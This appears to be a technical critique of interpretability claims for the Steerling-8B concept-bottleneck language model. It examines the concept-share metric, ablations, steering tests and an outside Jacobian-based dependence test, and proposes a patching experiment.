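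For mid-training, the developers added a penalty on covariance between ε and k̂. If both penalties reached zero in this example and h stayed the same, the labelled part would have to be 1.9 × round, which is the features-first result, with the same confounded coefficient as before. Neither penalty rules out nonlinear copies, which are probably why the correlation penalty failed when Zabounidis and colleagues tested it.

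As a further check on separation, Ismail and colleagues report that probes detect concepts better from the concept representations than from the residual, and that this advantage persists in larger models. The residual could still contain most of the same information in a form that is harder to read with a probe.

During training, true labels replace some of the model's own predictions. This gives the output layer reliable concepts early on and makes it harder for the model to encode other information in the activations. At the start, k̂_true always replaces k̂, and h − k̂_true always replaces û. These add up to h, so the output layer initially receives the ordinary hidden state. Both replacement rates fall gradually to one half during the main run and reach zero by the end of mid-training.

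### The concept share and the ablations

To measure how well this works, the developers calculate what they call concept contribution:

concept share = (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

They average it over predictions on text the model did not see in training. They also tested several design choices on models with roughly 1 billion parameters, including removing the residual, as mentioned earlier.

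| Change to the design | Concept share | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the residual | 1.0, by construction | HellaSwag accuracy about 0.31 instead of 0.36, and worse prediction of text |
| Build the discovered directions from 256 shared ones | About 0.80 instead of 0.90 | No visible loss of capability |
| Raise the number of discovered concepts from three to five times the labelled ones | No measurable change | No measurable gain |
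| Phase out true labels completely in the main run | Not the main difference | Label match about 2.6 instead of 3.7 out of 5 |

(For the label match, a language model judges whether the tokens that a concept's direction favours fit its label.)

HellaSwag offers four answers to each question, so guessing would score 0.25. Without the residual, the model therefore lost nearly half of its margin over guessing. Compressing the discovered directions raised the residual's share from 10 to 20 per cent. The developers accepted this because the compression made that part of the model about 15 times smaller.

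In Steerling-8B, the concept share rose from 0.62 early in the main run to 0.851 at its end, and mid-training raised it to 0.876. It also rose with training compute across the smaller models. The curve fitted to those models predicted a concept share of 0.919 for the 8B model, which would have left 8.1 per cent for the residual. The residual's actual share was 12.4 per cent, about one and a half times the prediction. The upward trend looks sound, but the curve explains only about half of the variation among the small models, so it is a poor guide to how small the residual will become.

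### What the concept share leaves out

The formula adds up absolute values, so contributions that cancel still count. Suppose the labelled part adds 10 to a token's score, the discovered part subtracts 9, and the residual adds 1. The score is 2, and half of it comes from the residual, but the formula gives a concept share of 19/20, or 95 per cent.

A part can also have a large share without affecting the choice of token, because only differences between scores matter for that choice.

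| Part | Score for "acid" | Score for "base" |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 6 | 6 |
| Discovered | 4 | 4 |
| Residual | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 10 |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the concept share for "acid" is 10/11, or 91 per cent, but the residual alone makes the model rank "acid" above "base". The real model may not have this problem, but the metric would not detect it if it did.

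The share also counts discovered concepts as explained. Guide Labs' measurements give some support for this. A language model rated labelled and discovered concepts about equally crisp, mostly 7 to 8 out of 10. However, on a coherence score calculated from the model's representations, labelled concepts centred on 0.35 to 0.45 and discovered ones on 0.20 to 0.30. A user who wants predictions to rely on concepts defined in advance needs the share for labelled concepts alone.

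The concept share can also rise while the parts become less distinct. In the last third of the main run, the concept share kept climbing while the independence loss rose sharply. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* attributes the higher loss to heavier text masking and less use of true labels, which left the labelled and discovered parts with overlapping information. Mid-training reduced the independence loss by 19 per cent.

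### Removing the residual and steering the model

Guide Labs also tested the trained model with the residual removed. The release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports "only a small effect" on several benchmarks. This is better evidence than the concept share because it measures what the model does without ε.

The smaller model performed worse without a residual, but it was trained without one, whereas Steerling-8B was trained with a residual that sometimes had parts removed. This difference may explain why the two results seem to conflict. A residual may help mainly during training, by giving the network a direct path to the output while the concepts are still poor. Model size could also matter. Either way, the experiment leaves the discovered part in place, so it can't show how much the labelled concepts contribute.

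The steering results are less favourable. The developers steered the model towards each of 72 random concepts by adding the concept's direction to the hidden states in earlier layers. A language model then rated the generated text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and for its quality.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the concept in the prompt, before mid-training | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
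| Steering, before mid-training | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Before mid-training, about a third of the concepts, apparently rarer ones, never became active, however strongly the developers tried to activate them. The concept share was already about 0.85 at that stage, so a high share can coexist with poor control over many individual concepts.

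Mid-training included short phases that rewarded the model for responding to injected concepts, but a smaller comparison suggests that these phases only partly explain why it passes the test. A run of 10 billion tokens reached a concept score of 1.208 without them and 1.244 with them. Quality rose more, from 0.989 to 1.139.

Steering is also weak evidence of how credit is divided in ordinary predictions, because the added direction can change the discovered part and the residual as well as the labelled part.

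### An outside test of dependence

The LessWrong user simulus objected in *simulus shortform* that training activations to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. Guide Labs reports an AUC of 96.2 per cent for detecting labelled concepts, but that doesn't show that the model uses them.

Barbiero and colleagues tested the dependence directly. They asked which small changes inside the network alter its output, and whether the same changes also alter the labelled concepts. For this they used Jacobians, which are tables of derivatives. One recorded how h̄ responds to small internal changes, as a stand-in for the output scores, and another did the same for the K most active labelled concepts. Each table defines a set of directions that have an effect. The measure is

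violation = 1 − ‖Q_cᵀQ_f‖² / r

Q_c and Q_f each contain mutually perpendicular unit directions, Q_c for the concepts and Q_f for h̄, and r is the number of directions in Q_f. The violation is 0 if every direction that affects h̄ lies in the span of Q_c, and 1 if the two sets are perpendicular to each other.

With about 500 concepts, or 1.5 per cent of the labelled ones, the violation fell below 0.1. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that Steerling's predictions depend almost entirely on those concepts. When they applied the measure to the written reasoning of Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model, the violation stayed above 0.8.

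The test excluded the discovered concepts, which Guide Labs includes in its concept share. It also appears to have left out the residual. In a follow-up, Barbiero and colleagues switched off all but the 16 most active concepts, and h̄ then depended on exactly 16 directions. If the calculation had included a freely varying ε, it would have restored the directions they removed, and h̄ would not have been limited to 16.

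The main result supports the same conclusion. Since 500 concepts can cover at most 500 directions, a violation below 0.1 means that h̄ varied in fewer than about 556 directions. With the residual included, h̄ equals h, which has 4,096 dimensions, though a network may use far fewer of them at any one point.

If the main test also left out both other parts, h̄ was just k̂, which depends on labelled concepts by definition. The test would then show how many labelled concepts k̂ depends on, but not how much of the output comes from k̂. The figure of 500 also needs explaining, because *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes a limit of 32 labelled concepts per token after mid-training. The test may have been run without this limit.

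The measure also ignores the size of each effect, apart from a cutoff that discards the weakest directions, so a direction that barely changes the output counts as much as one that decides it. Although the test came from outside the company, Barbiero and colleagues had heard the company's views, since they thank Ismail and Nguyen of Guide Labs for comments on a draft.

A more direct experiment would keep all three parts, patch one at a time from one text into another, and record how far the predicted tokens change. Doing this for the labelled part, the discovered part and the residual would measure their effects in the same units. Patching them in pairs would reveal information that two parts both carry. Guide Labs has published the model's weights, so other researchers could run this experiment.
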